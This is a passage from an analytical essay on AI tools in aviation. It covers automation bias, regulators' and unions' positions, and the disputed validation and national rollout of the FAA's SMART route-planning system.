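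The AI Act's wording on over-reliance is weaker than it looks, because a maker could meet a duty to keep users aware of automation bias with a warning and a training module. The controllers in Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment seemed to know that their conflict aid was imperfect, but it still harmed their performance. A stricter rule would require the maker to test users with wrong advice and report how often they catch it.

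Such tests are important because, under a principle in EASA's summary, organisations may not have to qualify an AI tool (formally prove that it is fit for its use) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If they rely on the output without that check, they should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. This is sensible as long as the check is real. A busy person who approves nearly everything is not verifying the output, but on paper the tool would appear to need less scrutiny.

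### Guidance for designers

The FAA has funded its own guidance on AI tools that raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) is for the specialists who design such tools and the managers who buy them. It covers air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance. Because it is guidance, programmes do not have to show that they have followed it.

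Kirwan's paper is more detailed, with 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to whether the organisation is ready. It covers more than a regulator would, including staff competence and well-being, because these may affect whether people detect an AI's errors. In Kirwan's view, AI may stop being just more automation when it moves from completing tasks on request to taking the initiative and negotiating. Kirwan also notes that the last change of this size, the arrival of glass cockpits, at first brought a series of accidents in which automation played a part.

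Kirwan applied the requirements to three HAIKU prototypes. One was the tower assistant. Another helps a startled pilot focus on the right instruments during the disruption, which usually lasts about 20 seconds. The third helps a crew choose another airport. The trials suggest that design teams find the list usable and learn from it, but they do not show that pilots or controllers perform better with the resulting designs. With 165 items on the list, a team could also be tempted to treat them all as equally important.

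### What aviation professionals want

In a survey of European aviation professionals about eight imagined uses of AI, EASA (2025) found an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7. Respondents worried that people would lose knowledge and abilities if AI took over their tasks, and a strong majority wanted close regulation. About two-thirds rejected at least one of the eight uses, but this need not mean widespread opposition, because the same result would occur if each person independently rejected each use with a probability of only 13%. Since the uses were imagined, the answers are better evidence of what professionals fear than of how they would behave with a real tool.

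In its 2026 report, IFATCA expects de-skilling wherever tools take over understanding traffic, managing conflicts or configuring sectors without keeping controllers mentally involved. It wants controllers to stay active in the main decisions and to have clear fallback procedures, training for degraded modes and displays that help them take tasks back quickly. It accepts extra workload from a new tool only if the tool brings a real gain in safety.

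The federation also argues that controllers cannot be fully accountable for errors that come from opaque software they had no part in designing. This argument protects controllers' interests, as a union would, but it also concerns safety. A controller who expects to be blamed for any departure from the software's advice has a reason to follow it even when she doubts it. The position is not binding, and the report presents no measurements of its own. IFATCA does see real potential for AI in processing speech and images and in prediction, which narrows the dispute, since the largest AI tool now in American air traffic management is a prediction tool.

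### SMART and its chain of reviewers

The FAA's SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 data streams, including weather, schedules and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest routes. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the agency ordered SMART in June 2026 together with a new system for managing traffic flows. Air Space Intelligence is building both under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

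A suggestion passes through several people before it affects a flight:

1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward recommendations.
2. The FAA's national command center in Warrenton, Virginia, sends them on to the air traffic facilities concerned.
3. Local managers decide whether to use them, according to AVweb.
4. The airline accepts or declines the new route for its flight, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

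Having several people review suggestions gives strong protection if they have different information. If three reviewers each catch 80% of bad suggestions independently, only 0.8% get through. But suppose a fifth of the bad suggestions come from a wrong forecast that all three reviewers see and none can check. Then at least 20% get through, 25 times as many. A local manager who looks at a separate weather radar may therefore add more safety than two more reviewers who see the same information as SMART.

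Early results are favourable but limited. According to the FAA, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The system had therefore helped to reroute fewer than four flights a day. Even if none of the 180 had trouble because of the new route, the true rate of such trouble could be as high as 1.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

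Delta Air Lines told the Atlanta newspaper that FAA facilities in the area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (86%). Managers therefore do not approve everything, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the eight recommendations they rejected were the bad ones. The FAA could check by working out afterwards how each rejected route would have turned out, and doing the same for a sample of accepted routes.

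### The dispute over validation

When SMART launched on 21 September, it covered three airports around Washington, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to "slow roll" the tool, FedScoop reported. It expanded to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October and to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November. By then, the FAA was 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, according to a letter from 24 House Democrats that MeriTalk describes.

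The FAA defends SMART as a planning layer. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres. He said the FAA had expanded it because airlines and others wanted to test it on more routes, and that the agency was still validating it with them. When asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, he named none but mentioned a safety officer working with the project.

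Air Space Intelligence takes the same position. Its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told KUNR that the machine never makes a decision, and that much of the scepticism comes from people not knowing how the tool works. But the lawmakers mainly want evidence of how accurate the tool is, and knowing how it works would not provide that.

In October, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause the tool until it answered their questions about testing and oversight. They said some frontline staff had heard about it only days beforehand or not at all, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. The following week, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. In the November letter, lawmakers asked for the validation data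 and the safeguards that would keep traffic moving if SMART failed, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who questioned the pace, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

The controllers' union has been more cautious than either side. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association told WVIA that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and could not speak to its effect on controllers. It later said that new technology should complement controllers' judgement, not replace it. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, said that labour groups were contradicting the FAA's assurance that controllers' procedures had not changed, but the union's public statements do not contradict it. Jim Starnes of the flight dispatchers' union, whose members would handle the reroutes at the airlines, said of SMART's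 impact, "we don't know yet".

The FAA is right that an error by SMART is much less dangerous than one by a tool that separates aircraft, so it can reasonably accept a shorter trial. Some of the lawmakers' language, such as the fear that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information, suits a chatbot better than a system that forecasts traffic. But the lawmakers have a strong case on validation. While SMART ran in only a few regions, the FAA could compare delays and overloaded sectors there with those elsewhere. The national expansion made that comparison impossible, and without published benchmarks, nobody outside the agency can tell what result would have stopped the rollout.

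The FAA could still run a cheaper test. Bedford told the subcommittee that a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather information showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find other routes. The FAA could run the software on the data recorded before that storm to see what it would have recommended, then do the same for days when its forecast was wrong.

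### Why losing a planning tool is different

If SMART stops working, traffic managers can keep flights on the ground while they plan with the older tools. But a controller's conflict-resolution tool may stop working when two aircraft are 40 miles apart and flying towards each other at the same height, each covering 8 miles a minute. The aircraft will be less than 5 miles apart in just over two minutes, and neither can stop, so the controller must already have the skill to separate them.

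A planning tool can still create work for the controllers who keep aircraft apart, even if it is completely separate from their equipment. If SMART finds a gap in a line of storms and managers send ten flights through it, each reroute may look sensible to the people who approve it. But if the gap closes early, ten pilots may ask the same controller for a different heading within a few minutes.

The danger grows if planners use better forecasts to fill sectors closer to their limits. The FAA expects SMART to increase capacity. Managers could keep some of that capacity in reserve, particularly near storms, where a wrong forecast would create the most work for controllers.

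Planners may lose skills too. With fewer than four reroutes a day, SMART had hardly begun to replace planners' judgement by November 2026, so losing SMART then would have made little difference. After several years of routine use, some planners may never have planned a day of storms without it. The FAA could guard against this by having them draft their own plan on some days before they open SMART's. This would keep them in practice, and comparing the two plans would provide the evidence on SMART's accuracy that Congress has asked for.
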